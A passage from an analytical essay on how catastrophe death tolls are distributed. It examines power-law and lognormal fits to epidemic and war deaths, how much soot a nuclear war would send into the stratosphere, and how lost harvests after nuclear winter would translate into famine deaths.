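A second study, Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), covers 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens to COVID-19. The average toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000. The study's summary figures imply that the worst tenth of these epidemics caused at least 65% of all the deaths, and that the Black Death alone caused at least 39%. Epidemics of this size therefore pass the 10% test on the raw record, without a fitted curve. Samples from fat-tailed distributions tend to understate this share, so the true share is probably higher.

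The exponent is much less certain. Cirillo and Taleb estimated it at about 0.62 from the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, using the same conversion as for wars. Two standard errors in either direction give a range of 0.38 to 1.7, and a power law with an exponent of 1.7 would not be tail-dominated.

They also tracked the largest epidemic's share of all epidemic deaths as more epidemics were added to the record. If the mean is finite, this share should eventually shrink to zero, but it had not. They took this as a sign that the mean would be infinite if the size of the population did not limit the death toll.

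Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that the test cannot support that inference with only 72 events. When he fitted a lognormal to the same data and simulated 72 epidemics from it, the largest epidemic's share behaved much as it does in the real record, even though the lognormal has a finite mean. The lognormal fitted significantly better than a power law when the smaller epidemics were included, but not for the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths alone. The fitted power-law exponent also kept rising as he raised the minimum death toll, as it would for a lognormal, whereas a true power law would have a stable exponent.

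Corral makes a good case for the lognormal, but his fitted curve has a spread of 3.58, wider than any in the earlier table. If tolls above 8 billion count as 8 billion, epidemics that kill more than a tenth of humanity still account for about 60% of expected deaths under this curve, and about one in 2,900 epidemics would kill everyone. Hanson's conclusion about plagues can therefore hold under a lognormal too, provided that the fitted curve is accurate for tolls many times larger than any in the data.

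The record also depends on its end date. Cirillo and Taleb finished their paper in April 2020, when COVID-19 was months old. The pandemic's official death toll later passed 7 million, which would put it in the deadliest tenth of their list. To test the effect of errors, they varied every toll at random by up to 20%, but estimates for some historical events differ by far more than that.

### Extending the curves to extinction

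A downward bend in the tail beyond the recorded events can decide whether Hanson is right, but it hardly affects tail dominance by the 10% standard. Suppose battle deaths follow Clauset's exponent of 0.53 up to 80 million, about 1% of today's population. If the exponent stays at 0.53 up to the cap, wars that kill more than 10% of humanity supply about 66% of expected deaths. If it rises to 2 above 80 million, they supply only about 6%. Even then, the worst tenth of wars above Clauset's minimum supply about 97% of expected deaths.

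Estimates of extinction risk depend even more on how the distribution behaves beyond the largest recorded events. The figures below all come from records of war or other conflict. The rows for fits to yearly data come from Vasco Grilo's essay *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, which uses conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000.

| Method | Annual probability that conflict kills everyone |
|---|---|
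| 95th percentile of about 111 types of curve, fitted to the worst tenth of years | 1 in 20 |
| Exponent of 0.41 with the hard cutoff | 1 in 1,000 |
| Exponent of 0.53 extended to 8 billion battle deaths | 1 in 5,700 |
| Power law fitted to the worst 48% of years | 1 in 8,000 |
| Power law fitted to years above 0.1% of world population | 1 in 100,000 |
| Exponent of 0.41 with the soft cutoff | less than 1 in 3 million |
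| Power law fitted to the worst 32 years | 1 in 110 billion |

Changing the exponent by one standard error moves the estimate from 1 in 5,700 to about 1 in 2,200 or 1 in 15,000, depending on the direction. But most of the variation in the table comes from the choice of curve and the years used to fit it.

Grilo rejects the highest figure because a 5% annual risk would have left humanity almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. This reasoning is sound, but it cannot rule out an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, which would have left a 55% chance of survival over the same period. He gives most weight to the worst years because he considers them the most relevant to extinction, and he concludes that the risk is astronomically low.

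His data do show a concentration of deaths. The 22% of years in which conflict killed more than 0.1% of the world's people account for 76% of the deaths, measured as shares of population. Above 0.1%, the curve falls much faster, and this bend produces his very low estimates. He attributes the bend to the limit on how many people can die. But the worst year in the data killed only about 1% of the world's population, and at that level the limit should have almost no effect. Even Hanson's soft cutoff would reduce that year's toll by only about 1%.

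The bend more likely comes from using yearly totals. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, but only about 0.5% a year. A bend in yearly deaths may therefore reflect how quickly past wars killed people, and a long war could still kill far more people in total. Bad years also cluster. Grilo's worst years fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War, so his 32 worst years may represent only a few independent conflicts. He fitted these power laws with least squares on logarithmic axes, the method that Clauset and colleagues advise against.

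Even the dates of the worst years depend on a rough correction for deaths missing from early records. Peter Brecke, who compiled the conflict data, guessed that the records captured only 3% to 5% of deaths in 1400, and called his guesses little better than wild ones. Grilo used these guesses to scale up the early tolls. Without the correction, the worst years would fall in the two world wars.

Counting whole events instead of years gives a less abrupt bend. Jacob Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of the people then alive. Seventeen of them (eight famines, five wars and four epidemics) killed at least 1% in less than a decade.

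The frequency of these fast catastrophes is roughly proportional to 1/r when r, the fraction killed, is above 1%. Since 1500, those that killed at least 1% have occurred about twice a century. Those that killed at least 10% have occurred about once in five centuries, so that rate is based on only about one event.

A 1/r law has a tail exponent of 1, so catastrophes that kill 10% to 100% of humanity would contribute as many expected deaths as those that kill 1% to 10%. Below 1%, however, Steinhardt found fewer events than the law predicts, and his frequencies imply an exponent of about 0.6 between 0.1% and 1%. If that exponent also held for smaller events, and the 1/r law held up to the cap, catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity would contribute about 38% of expected deaths, which is less than Hanson's "most".

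These figures also allow a rough check on Hanson's hard cutoff. A 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a war kills everyone, combined with an exponent of 0.41, implies a war that kills at least 1% of humanity about every 150 years, or about 13 such wars over 2,000 years. Steinhardt's list has five, but it leaves out wars that lasted a decade or more, and early records have gaps. The difference therefore suggests that Hanson's rate is somewhat high but is not enough to refute it.

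The exponent rises with severity in both Steinhardt's data and Corral's. Steinhardt suggests that the tail may really bend downward or that records of smaller events may be missing. Either explanation weakens Hanson's case, because the low exponents from smaller events would overstate how heavy the far tail is. But neither shows that the tail keeps bending until the risk of extinction becomes negligible.

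Deaths are also hard to assign to a single hazard. Famine and disease killed many people during the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, and Steinhardt's list includes the rebellion as both a war and a famine. In the Second World War, battle deaths were less than a quarter of the total. If famine and disease add proportionally more deaths in larger wars, the exponent for battle deaths will be higher than the exponent for total deaths, and Clauset's figure will understate how heavy the tail of total deaths is.

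All these extrapolations assume that the largest events arise in the same way as smaller ones. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* describes this as an implication of Lewis Fry Richardson's power law for wars. If one function covers every size, small and catastrophic wars are not fundamentally different statistically. Technology could break that pattern. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a Roman war could not have reached Australia or the Americas, so geography limited ancient wars in a way that no longer applies. Grilo replies that weapons also improved greatly between 1400 and 2000, and that the far tail of his data is still thin.

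Grilo's reply is reasonable for weapons that kill more people in the places where they are used. It is weaker for nuclear weapons, because smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests in countries that took no part in the war. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only against two cities, in 1945, so no exponent fitted to past wars reflects the effects of a large nuclear exchange.

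## How much soot a nuclear war would put in the stratosphere

Researchers estimate the effects of a nuclear war by multiplying several physical quantities, because there is no record of such wars to extrapolate from. Burning cities produce black smoke, and some of it may rise into the stratosphere, the dry layer of air that begins about 12 km up in middle latitudes and higher in the tropics. Rain removes smoke below that layer within days or weeks, but smoke in the stratosphere can stay for years, absorbing sunlight and cooling the ground, which is called nuclear winter.

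The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) divides the path from weapons to people into six stages: the use of the weapons, the fires and their emissions, the rise and spread of the smoke, the change in climate, the damage to ecosystems, and the effects on societies and economies. The first three stages determine the soot injection, the mass of black smoke that reaches the stratosphere, in teragrams (1 Tg is a million tonnes):

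soot injection = detonations × share on cities × area burned per detonation × fuel per unit area × share of fuel burned × soot per unit of fuel burned × share of soot that reaches the stratosphere

The four terms from burned area to soot per unit of fuel follow a method that Seiler and Crutzen published in 1980 for burning vegetation.

### How far a war would escalate

Grilo estimated the number of detonations from forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In August and September 2023, those users gave a 32% chance of at least one nuclear attack before 2050. They put the chance of at least 100 detonations, given an attack, at 39%, and the chance of at least 1,000 at 11%. Grilo fitted a curve through those two points, for a world with about 9,400 warheads. The curve's median is about 35 detonations and its mean is about 342.

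The mean number of detonations is ten times the median because a few very large wars contribute most of it. Wars with at least 1,070 detonations have a 10.3% probability in Grilo's fit and average 2,090 detonations, so they account for 63% of the mean. If the amount of soot per detonation doesn't depend on the size of the war, the tail dominates expected soot too. The largest tenth of wars would account for the same share of expected soot as of expected detonations, and the sootiest tenth of outcomes would account for at least that much.

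The fit is weakest at the extreme end, which matters most. Metaculus also asked forecasters directly how many weapons would detonate, and their answers had a median of about 9 and a 95th percentile of about 8,400, compared with 1,810 for Grilo's curve. A 5% chance of at least 8,400 detonations would contribute at least 420 to the mean, which is more than Grilo's entire mean. He preferred the two questions about escalation because he expected forecasters to handle the extreme end better when asked about it specifically. That is reasonable, but nobody can check either set of answers because no nuclear exchange has ever taken place.

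The forecasts are also three years old. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The National Academies noted in 2025 that neither country was still fulfilling all its provisions, and the treaty's term ended in February 2026.

The National Academies built four scenarios for other researchers to model, without assigning them probabilities. They assumed that countries would use about half of their weapons, since some would be in reserve, under maintenance or destroyed before launch. They warned that the number of warheads could be more than double or less than half the number they assumed. The yields in the table are totals, in megatons of TNT.

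| Scenario | Warheads | On or near cities | Yield on or near cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (United States and Russia) | 2,000 | 400 | 88 Mt |
| Moderate (United States and China) | 400 | 180 | 84 Mt |
| Regional (India and Pakistan) | 150 | 20 | 0.4 Mt |
| Single demonstration | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The large war uses five times as many warheads as the moderate one but puts only 5% more explosive yield on or near cities. If soot depends mainly on urban yield, the two wars would produce about the same amount. Grilo assumed instead that 21.5% of weapons would hit cities in a war of any size, again using a Metaculus forecast. If targeting followed the scenarios, expected soot would depend less on the very largest wars and more on whether a war involves more than a few hundred warheads.

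The share used on cities is 20% in the large scenario, 45% in the moderate one and 13% in the regional one. Two influential studies from 1983 and 1985 used 20% and 28% for a superpower war. The similarity of these figures is weak evidence that they are right, because all of them are assumptions about what commanders would choose. The scenarios assign most weapons to military forces (counterforce targets) because the committee expected each side to try to stop the other from firing again. Some military targets are near cities, so a war without deliberate attacks on cities and industry (countervalue attacks) could still burn urban areas.

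Grilo counted no soot from counterforce attacks. He estimated that their targets hold about 30 kg of fuel per square metre, which he considered too little to send much soot into the stratosphere.

### What would burn

A nuclear fireball ignites exposed material with a pulse of heat, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines and electrical equipment. Heat spreads over the surface of an expanding sphere, so doubling a weapon's yield should roughly double the area where a given material catches fire. Blast energy fills a volume, so the area of blast damage grows more slowly, as yield to the power of two-thirds. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima, of about 15 kilotons (kt), burned 11.65 km². Scaling that area up to the average American warhead, which Grilo puts at 189 kt, gives about 147 km² by the heat rule and 63 km² by the blast rule. Grilo found that results from Nukemap, an online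 calculator of weapon effects, fit the heat rule. Hills, buildings and haze would block some of the heat.

Estimates of fuel per unit area vary far more. According to the National Academies, a detailed inventory put the average for American cities at 14 to 21 kg per square metre, including open ground. Published figures for city centres range from 100 to 625 kg per square metre. Toon and colleagues estimated fuel from population, at 11 tonnes per person. A later study of Washington, DC found between 3 and 38 tonnes per person, depending on the district's land use.

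The fuel load also helps determine what kind of fire develops. In a firestorm, many fires merge under a single column of rising air that draws in wind from all sides, and nearly everything flammable burns. Researchers derived the usual conditions for a firestorm from the Second World War: at least 39 or 40 kg of fuel per square metre, half of the buildings alight at once, wind below 3.6 m/s and a burning area of more than 1.3 km². The minimum fuel load is the estimated load at Hiroshima, while Hamburg had around 150 to 195 kg per square metre.

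Where these conditions do not hold, the result may be a conflagration, a fire with a wind-driven front. Many climate studies assume that every detonation causes a mass fire, which the committee considers unlikely.

Collapsed concrete can bury fuel and keep it from burning. The committee cites an estimate that rubble could reduce the initial fire by up to 30% or 40%, but nobody knows how it would affect the fire later. Earlier studies assumed that between 19% and 75% of urban fuel would burn. Toon and colleagues (2019) assumed that 100% would burn in a firestorm and 50% in a conflagration.

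They also assumed that each kilogram of burned fuel would produce 20 g of soot. Measurements average 7.7 g for burning buildings and about 0.5 g for forests. Burning oil can produce 39 to 53 g, so a city with large fuel depots might produce more soot per kilogram than the average for buildings. Most of the building measurements come from small experimental fires, and none come from a burning city.

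### The dispute between Toon and Reisner

Brian Toon of the University of Colorado and Alan Robock of Rutgers University, with colleagues including Michael Mills and Joshua Coupe, have published several studies that predict severe cooling after a nuclear war. In one scenario, India and Pakistan detonate 100 weapons of 15 kt each on cities. They estimated that the fires would emit 6.25 Tg of soot and that rain would remove 20% of it on the way up, leaving 5 Tg.

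Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, studied the same war in 2018 and concluded that significant global cooling was highly unlikely. They simulated how high smoke would rise from the fire after one detonation, rather than assuming a height, and scaled the result up to 100 detonations. With all buildings left standing, the fires emitted 3.69 Tg of soot, but only 0.23 Tg rose above 12 km. They then used a climate model to track the soot for several years. About 0.8 Tg stayed aloft after the first rains, compared with 3.4 Tg when the same model started from Mills's assumed soot distribution.

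The total emissions are similar in the two studies, so the published disagreement is mainly about how high the soot rises. Height matters, as wildfires show. The National Academies cite estimates that all the world's vegetation fires emit 1.9 to 3.9 Tg of soot in an average year, close to the amounts at issue here. These fires don't cause a nuclear winter, because most of their soot stays low enough for rain to remove it.

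Robock and colleagues replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel, about 10 kg per square metre, and stopped the simulation too early. The fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours, and a longer fire would supply more heat to lift the soot. The Los Alamos team answered that thin, fast-burning fuel drives the strongest updraft and is mostly gone within 30 minutes. By then the fire has used up much of the nearby oxygen and warmed the air above, which makes it harder for later smoke to rise. They attributed the long firestorm in Dresden partly to incendiary bombs, which kept adding flammable material.

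The record of past fires supports Robock on duration. In Hamburg, the fire was most intense two to three hours after the bombing, and Hiroshima followed a similar course. In the Los Alamos simulation, total soot emissions were 32% higher at 40 minutes than at 20 minutes, so the fire was still producing soot after 20 minutes. But the incendiary raid on Hamburg took time to set the city alight, whereas a nuclear fireball ignites a large area almost at once, so a modern fire could peak sooner.

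To answer the complaint about fuel, Reisner's team ran two more simulations, with 52 and 726 kg of fuel per square metre. The fire with the most fuel was clearly a firestorm, with winds of nearly 180 m/s. Yet the share of soot that rose above 12 km hardly changed. It was 6.2% in the original run with rubble, 5.5% with 52 kg and 6.4% with 726 kg.

Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, got a very different result. They took the 5 Tg of soot from the earlier studies as given and modelled how high it would rise. When 160 kg of fuel burned per square metre, the soot rose high enough to affect the global climate. With 10 kg, the soot stayed in the lower and middle atmosphere, where rain soon removed it, and there was no global effect. Grilo reads their results as showing that even 50 kg sent very little soot into the stratosphere.

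The two laboratories therefore agree that a low-fuel fire would do little to the climate, but disagree about whether more fuel lifts a larger share of the soot. Building surveys offer some evidence of how much fuel South Asian cities contain. Homes in Kanpur, India, held an average of 30 kg of fuel per square metre of floor. At that density, a district would need more than five storeys of housing over all its ground, including streets and courtyards, to reach Livermore's 160 kg per square metre of ground. Three-storey homes covering 40% of the ground would give 36 kg, just below the usual minimum for a firestorm. That is more than Los Alamos first assumed, but much closer to its figure than to Livermore's.

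### Moisture and rain

Low fuel might matter less if water vapour helps the smoke rise. As moist air rises and cools, its vapour condenses into cloud and releases heat, which makes the smoke column more buoyant. Tarshish and Romps (2022) found that firestorm plumes need this heat to reach the stratosphere. The Los Alamos fire model did not include the storm cloud that a large fire creates, so it could have underestimated how high the smoke would go. Wildfires, which usually have much less fuel than a city centre, have sent smoke directly into the stratosphere through such clouds.

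The same clouds produce rain, which washes soot out, so adding moisture to a model could raise or lower the estimate. The National Academies call this wet removal "a major unknown". How much soot the rain removes depends on the size and shape of the particles and on whether organic compounds coat them, since some coatings attract water.

Toon's group assumes that rain removes 20% of the soot as it rises, but this figure has little support. It goes back to a 1990 paper that gave a range of 10% to 25% and cited "current data" without discussing them. A later justification compares smoke with carbon monoxide, which rain hardly removes. The ratio of smoke particles to carbon monoxide ranges from 5 to 20 near natural fires, in the units used, and was about 7 in a Canadian plume that had reached the stratosphere. Depending on the starting ratio, rain could have removed between none and 65% of the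 smoke. The middle of the range of starting ratios implies 44%. Grilo pointed this out to Toon, who kept 20% as his best guess.

Soot that doesn't initially reach the stratosphere can still rise into it later, because sunlight heats the dark particles and the air around them. This effect helps explain why recent estimates can be much higher than early ones. In the baseline scenario of the 1983 study that made nuclear winter famous, urban fires emitted about 46 Tg of soot, but only 3.5 Tg, or 8%, reached the stratosphere. That is close to the Los Alamos figure for the first 40 minutes.

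### Soot per kiloton

Grilo expressed both views as the soot injected per kiloton detonated on cities. He obtained 3.15×10⁻⁵ Tg from the Los Alamos work and 2.15×10⁻³ Tg, about 68 times as much, from Toon's. Neither team published these figures, which result from Grilo's own adjustments.

Grilo first set the fuel load to 221 kg per square metre for both studies. Toon's 2008 study of a much larger war implies about 29 kg, so this change multiplied its soot estimate by 7.5. For the Los Alamos study, he interpolated between the two high-fuel simulations and then reduced the soot to 2.1% of its simulated mass. In the Los Alamos model, all the carbon in burned fuel became soot, which Reisner's team acknowledged made the amount of soot too high by a factor of 10 to 100. Grilo also allowed for rubble and for the soot that sunlight would lift after the first 40 minutes.

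The share of soot that reaches the stratosphere, 70% for Toon and 21% for Los Alamos, explains a factor of 3.3 of the difference. The remaining factor of about 20 comes from the soot emitted per kiloton. Soot per kilogram of burned fuel is similar in both calculations, so the main reason must be that much less fuel burns in the Los Alamos simulations. Raising the fuel load 14-fold in those simulations, from 52 to 726 kg, raised emissions only 2.8-fold, whereas soot rises in direct proportion to fuel in Toon's method.

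The factor of 68 between the teams therefore depends on the assumed fuel load. It grows with that load, and 221 kg is more than ten times the average for American cities. At the 29 kg implied by Toon's 2008 study, the same method would give a factor of roughly 20. For the India–Pakistan war, the teams' published results of 5 Tg and 0.8 Tg differ by a factor of only about 6, but those results are not corrected for Los Alamos's exaggerated figure for soot production.

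The National Academies' large scenario puts 88 megatons on or near cities, which would inject 2.8 Tg or 189 Tg of soot, depending on which of Grilo's two figures is used. For the regional scenario, the results are 0.01 Tg and 0.9 Tg. Even 0.9 Tg is well below Toon's 5 Tg, mainly because the regional scenario puts only 20 weapons on or near cities, compared with Toon's 100. The committee did not calculate soot injections itself. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, its members said at a webinar on the study that only the larger scenarios would be likely to have global effects through the stratosphere, and that for smaller wars it would depend on the context.

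### Which links are widest

The table gives low and high values for each factor after the number of detonations. These values come from the studies and scenarios above and are not formal confidence limits. The fuel loads are the ones Los Alamos and Livermore used for the same war.

| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weapons on or near cities | 13% | 45% | 3.4 |
| Area burned by a 189 kt weapon | 63 km² | 147 km² | 2.3 |
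| Fuel per square metre | 10 kg | 160 kg | 16 |
| Share of fuel burned | 19% | 100% | 5.3 |
| Soot per kilogram of fuel burned | 7.7 g | 20 g | 2.6 |
| Share of soot that reaches the stratosphere | 21% | 70% | 3.3 |

If each range were a 90% interval for an independent, lognormal factor, the soot injection from a war with a known number of detonations would have a lognormal spread of 1.18. The worst tenth of outcomes would then account for 46% of the mean, slightly below the threshold for tail dominance. Fuel per square metre would account for half of the variance.

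The factors are probably not independent, though. More fuel makes a firestorm more likely, and a firestorm burns a larger share of the fuel and may lift a larger share of the soot. If those three factors were perfectly correlated, the spread would be 1.8 and the worst tenth of outcomes would account for about 70% of the mean. The true spread is likely to be between this value and the one for independent factors. Uncertainty about fires could therefore make expected soot tail-dominated even if the number of weapons used were known.

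Most of this uncertainty is epistemic, because the teams disagree about physics that would apply to every city. Averaging over the many cities in one war would even out local differences in fuel and weather, but not an error that biases the soot estimate for every fire in the same direction.

### From soot to cooling

Estimates of what happens to the soot are firmer once it reaches the stratosphere. Air there takes about three years to turn over, and no rain washes particles out. How long the soot lasts still depends on the size of the particles and how they clump together. The National Academies describe scientists' ability to simulate the climate as relatively robust, but their understanding of weapon use, fires, ecosystems and societies as much weaker.

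Toon and colleagues (2019) found that 16 to 36 Tg of soot would cool the Earth's surface by 2 to 5°C on average. Robock and colleagues (2007) found that 150 Tg would cool it by 7 to 8°C, and Coupe and colleagues (2019) also found a nuclear winter when they put the same amount into a newer model. About four times as much soot as in Toon's worst case thus produced only about one and a half times as much cooling, because adding smoke has less effect when smoke already blocks most of the sunlight.

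This saturation makes the range of cooling narrower than the range of soot, at least at the upper end. It doesn't settle the dispute, because Grilo's figures for the large scenario, 2.8 Tg and 189 Tg, lie on either side of the range where cooling rises fastest as soot increases. Harm also need not level off in the same way, since crops can fail completely when temperatures fall by only a few degrees.

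The National Academies identify fires and emissions, ecosystem services, and social and economic effects as the most uncertain parts of the chain. They judge that existing models can largely predict how high a plume will rise if given accurate information about the fire, but that models of how urban fires start and spread often can't provide that information. Their main recommendation is a series of model intercomparison projects, in which different teams run the same cases so that differences in results can be traced to the models. Each project would pass lower and upper bounds on its results to the next, from fuel and fire to smoke, climate and crops.

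On soot, such a project could have Los Alamos, Livermore and the university teams model the same city, with the same fuel and humidity, and compare how much burns and how high the smoke rises. The committee heard from Toon, Robock and Reisner but ran no models of its own, so its study does not resolve their disagreement. The UN General Assembly voted in 2024 to create a separate scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027.

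## How lost harvests turn into deaths

The harm function for a food shock relates deaths to the size of the harvest loss, or to the amount of soot that caused it. The curve is probably shaped like a stretched S. Small losses kill few people, because countries can draw on stocks, import food, or divert grain from animals to people. Once these options run out, each further loss leaves more people without enough food to survive, and deaths rise steeply. The curve then levels off as deaths approach the population cap.

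Modern data cover only the flat beginning of this curve, and the rest comes from models. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has kept harvest records since 1961, and in that time global yields have never fallen as much as 7% below normal.

### What a threshold and a ceiling do to the tail

If small injections of soot kill nobody, all expected deaths come from larger ones. A ceiling on deaths reduces the share that comes from the largest injections, because extra soot adds no deaths once the ceiling is reached.

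The table covers an imaginary war whose soot injection is lognormal, with a median of 5 Tg and a spread of 1.2, close to the 1.18 calculated above for a war with a known number of detonations. It shows how much of the expected death toll comes from the sootiest outcomes under four harm functions. In the last three, deaths rise linearly above the threshold.

| Harm function | Share from worst 10% | Share from worst 1% |
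|---|---|---|
| Deaths proportional to soot | 47% | 13% |
| No deaths below 10 Tg | 81% | 26% |
| No deaths below 10 Tg, ceiling reached at 100 Tg | 79% | 20% |
| No deaths below 10 Tg, ceiling reached at 50 Tg | 75% | 11% |

If injections below 10 Tg cause no deaths, an estimate that narrowly fails the test for tail dominance passes it easily. Those injections make up 72% of outcomes and supply 27% of the average soot. The ceiling on deaths barely changes the share of expected deaths that comes from the worst tenth of outcomes. It changes the share from the worst hundredth much more, because a war that injects 150 Tg then kills no more people than one that injects 50 or 100 Tg.

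Grilo assumed that the change in climate would cause negligible famine deaths below a threshold of about 11 Tg. David Denkenberger, who studies food supplies after catastrophes, objected that deaths would start to rise from the first teragram, since many people are already hungry. He is probably right, but a slow rise below the threshold hardly affects the average. If the ceiling is 5 billion deaths at 100 Tg, the average toll in this example is about 240 million. If each teragram below the threshold caused a million deaths, wars of less than 10 Tg would add under 3 million to that average.

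### Famine estimates from 5 to 150 Tg

Several recent estimates start from a study that Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues published in *Nature Food* in 2022. Xia's team used a climate model to simulate temperature, rainfall and sunlight after six soot injections. They fed the results into a model of ocean fisheries and a crop model covering maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. They assumed that other crops would lose the same proportion of calories as these four, and that livestock would shrink in line with pasture and feed.

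Cropland cooling peaked at 1.5°C after 5 Tg of soot and at 14.8°C after 150 Tg. Calories from the simulated crops fell by 7% on average in the first five years after 5 Tg, by up to 50% after 47 Tg, and by about 90% in the third and fourth years after 150 Tg. Fish catches fell much less, but wild ocean fish supply only about 0.5% of the calories people eat.

To estimate how many people would go without food, Xia's team assumed that all international food trade would stop and that people would eat all stored food in the first year. In their main results, people also eat half of the grain normally fed to livestock. Each country then gives 1,911 kcal a day to as many of its people as possible and nothing to the rest. The table shows the number left without food at the end of the second year, out of a 2010 population of 6.7 billion. The first five wars are between India and Pakistan, and the last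 includes attacks on the United States, Russia, China and several of their allies and rivals.

| Soot | Weapons | People without food | Share of population | People per Tg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kt | 255 million | 4% | 51 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kt | 926 million | 14% | 58 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kt | 1.4 billion | 21% | 53 million |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kt | 2.1 billion | 31% | 56 million |
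| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kt | 2.5 billion | 37% | 53 million |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kt | 5.3 billion | 80% | 36 million |

The ceiling is visible in the last row, where the number of people per teragram drops by a third. There is no threshold, though, because Xia's team assumed that trade would stop. They calculated that even with normal harvests, stopping trade would leave 5.2% of people, or about 350 million, without enough food. That is more than the 255 million at 5 Tg, where people eat half of the feed grain. In that scenario, the world would have 13.5% more food calories than in 2010. The deaths at 5 Tg therefore result mainly from food not reaching the countries that need it, rather than from the cold.

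Eating feed grain could replace lost harvests in a mild shock but would barely help in a severe one. After 5 Tg of soot, the food available in the United States would fall by 11% if farmers kept feeding livestock as usual, but would rise by 71% if people ate half of the feed grain. After 150 Tg, it would fall by 99% either way, because the feed crops would have failed too.

Estimating how many people the food could support by assuming that some get full rations and others get none is optimistic about survival. At 150 Tg, equal shares would be roughly 650 kcal a day per person, far below what a body burns at rest, so dividing the food equally could kill nearly everyone.

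The ration of 1,911 kcal per person per day may be too high. Grilo notes that the Central African Republic had a food supply of 1,729 kcal per person per day in 2015, and that recorded malnutrition deaths that year were about 0.06% of its population. But he suspects that the true number of malnutrition deaths worldwide is about ten times the recorded number, so this is weak evidence that people could survive on much less than the ration.

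Xia's team used one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model, with a single simulation for each injection above 5 Tg. Researchers built most crop models for today's climate or a warmer one, so nobody knows how well they work in sudden cold. The team's crop model leaves out killing frosts, extra ultraviolet light and the loss of pollinating insects, all of which would make harvests worse. It also predicted smaller losses at 5 Tg than the average of six other crop models. However, the study also leaves out most of the ways farmers and governments could respond, which could reduce the harm.

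### How far the response can move the toll

Xia's team also calculated how much food each person would have if trade continued and the world's food were shared equally. With 5 Tg of soot, people would have enough for normal activity even if they kept their livestock and wasted a fifth of the food in their homes. At 16 Tg, they would have enough if they wasted only a tenth. At 27 Tg, everyone could survive if households wasted nothing. At 47 Tg, if people also ate all the feed grain, each would have about 2,000 kcal a day, slightly more than the survival ration.

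For 47 Tg of soot and the same harvests, the estimated number of people without food ranges from almost none to 2.5 billion. Where the threshold lies depends as much on what people do as on how crops respond to cold.

A better response lowers expected deaths but makes the estimate depend more on the tail. If the threshold for famine deaths in the imaginary war rose from 10 Tg to 47 Tg, only 3% of outcomes would cause any famine deaths, and those outcomes would account for the whole average.

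Grilo had assumed that trade would continue, no food would be wasted and all feed grain would go to people, but that food would be shared unequally. He had put the threshold at 10.5 Tg in Xia's climate model. After noticing the result for 47 Tg, he wrote that he had probably overestimated famine deaths substantially, because unequal sharing seemed unlikely to lower the threshold by 36.5 Tg. Today's hunger is a reason to doubt that correction, since between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished in 2020 even though the world produced more than enough food for everyone.

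*Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) examines responses to the worst of these cases, 150 Tg. Its model allocates the available food month by month so that as few people as possible starve. It treats each country separately if trade stops, and the world as a whole if trade continues. The percentages below are the share of people who could receive 2,100 kcal a day, and each row adds measures to the previous one.

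| Measures taken | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Biofuel crops and feed go to people after 6 to 12 months, and waste falls | 29% | 52% |
| Stocks rationed, and people fed before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

With no trade and none of these measures, the food supply in the model could feed only 15% of people. Xia's team got 19% under similar assumptions. Both teams modelled the same nuclear winter, so their agreement is a check on the food accounting but is little evidence of whether the climate or harvest figures are right.

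Resilient foods are food sources that depend less on today's climate. Rivers and colleagues modelled crops that tolerate cool weather, seaweed, sugar made from wood fibre in converted paper mills, protein from bacteria that feed on methane, and 1.9 million km² of simple greenhouses. With trade, moving crops to more suitable places would by itself add about 350 kcal per person a day over the first 53 months. Without trade, these foods can arrive too late. In the model, many people in Nigeria would starve before then because the country has a late growing season and small food stocks.

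These results describe what is physically possible, and Rivers and colleagues call them a best case. The results assume $30 million to $300 million of technical preparation beforehand, working banks and stable currencies, and they leave out conflict, hoarding, economic collapse and frozen water pipes. Many of the researchers also work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, an organisation that promotes resilient foods. Xia's team thought it would be challenging to make such changes in time to affect food supplies in the second year.

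### Trade, fuel and seed

Trade makes the largest difference in the last row of the table, where it adds 41 percentage points. Places that still produced a surplus could feed the others. But trade would be hard to maintain even if every government wanted it to continue.

Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice after an injection of 37 Tg. They assumed that each country's exports would fall by the same percentage as its harvest. Most countries would then lose 50% to 100% of their food imports, mainly because the cold would hit the largest exporters hard.

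That assumption is optimistic for importers. A government that lost half its harvest would probably ban exports, and countries have restricted food exports in much smaller crises. But the model also leaves out new trading partners, which could soften the loss for some importers. The columns with and without trade in the work of Rivers and colleagues are both extremes, and the outcome of a real nuclear winter would probably fall between them. Preparation could help both the country that prepares and those that import from it, since a country that expects to feed itself is more likely to keep exporting.

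Neither Rivers and colleagues nor Xia's team modelled a loss of fuel, fertiliser, pesticides, machinery or imported seed. Harwell and Harwell estimated in a 1986 review that losing such inputs could cut farm output by up to half. If cold halved the harvest and the loss of inputs halved what remained, a quarter would be left. A war that injected 47 Tg of soot could then bring food production much closer to the level expected for 150 Tg.

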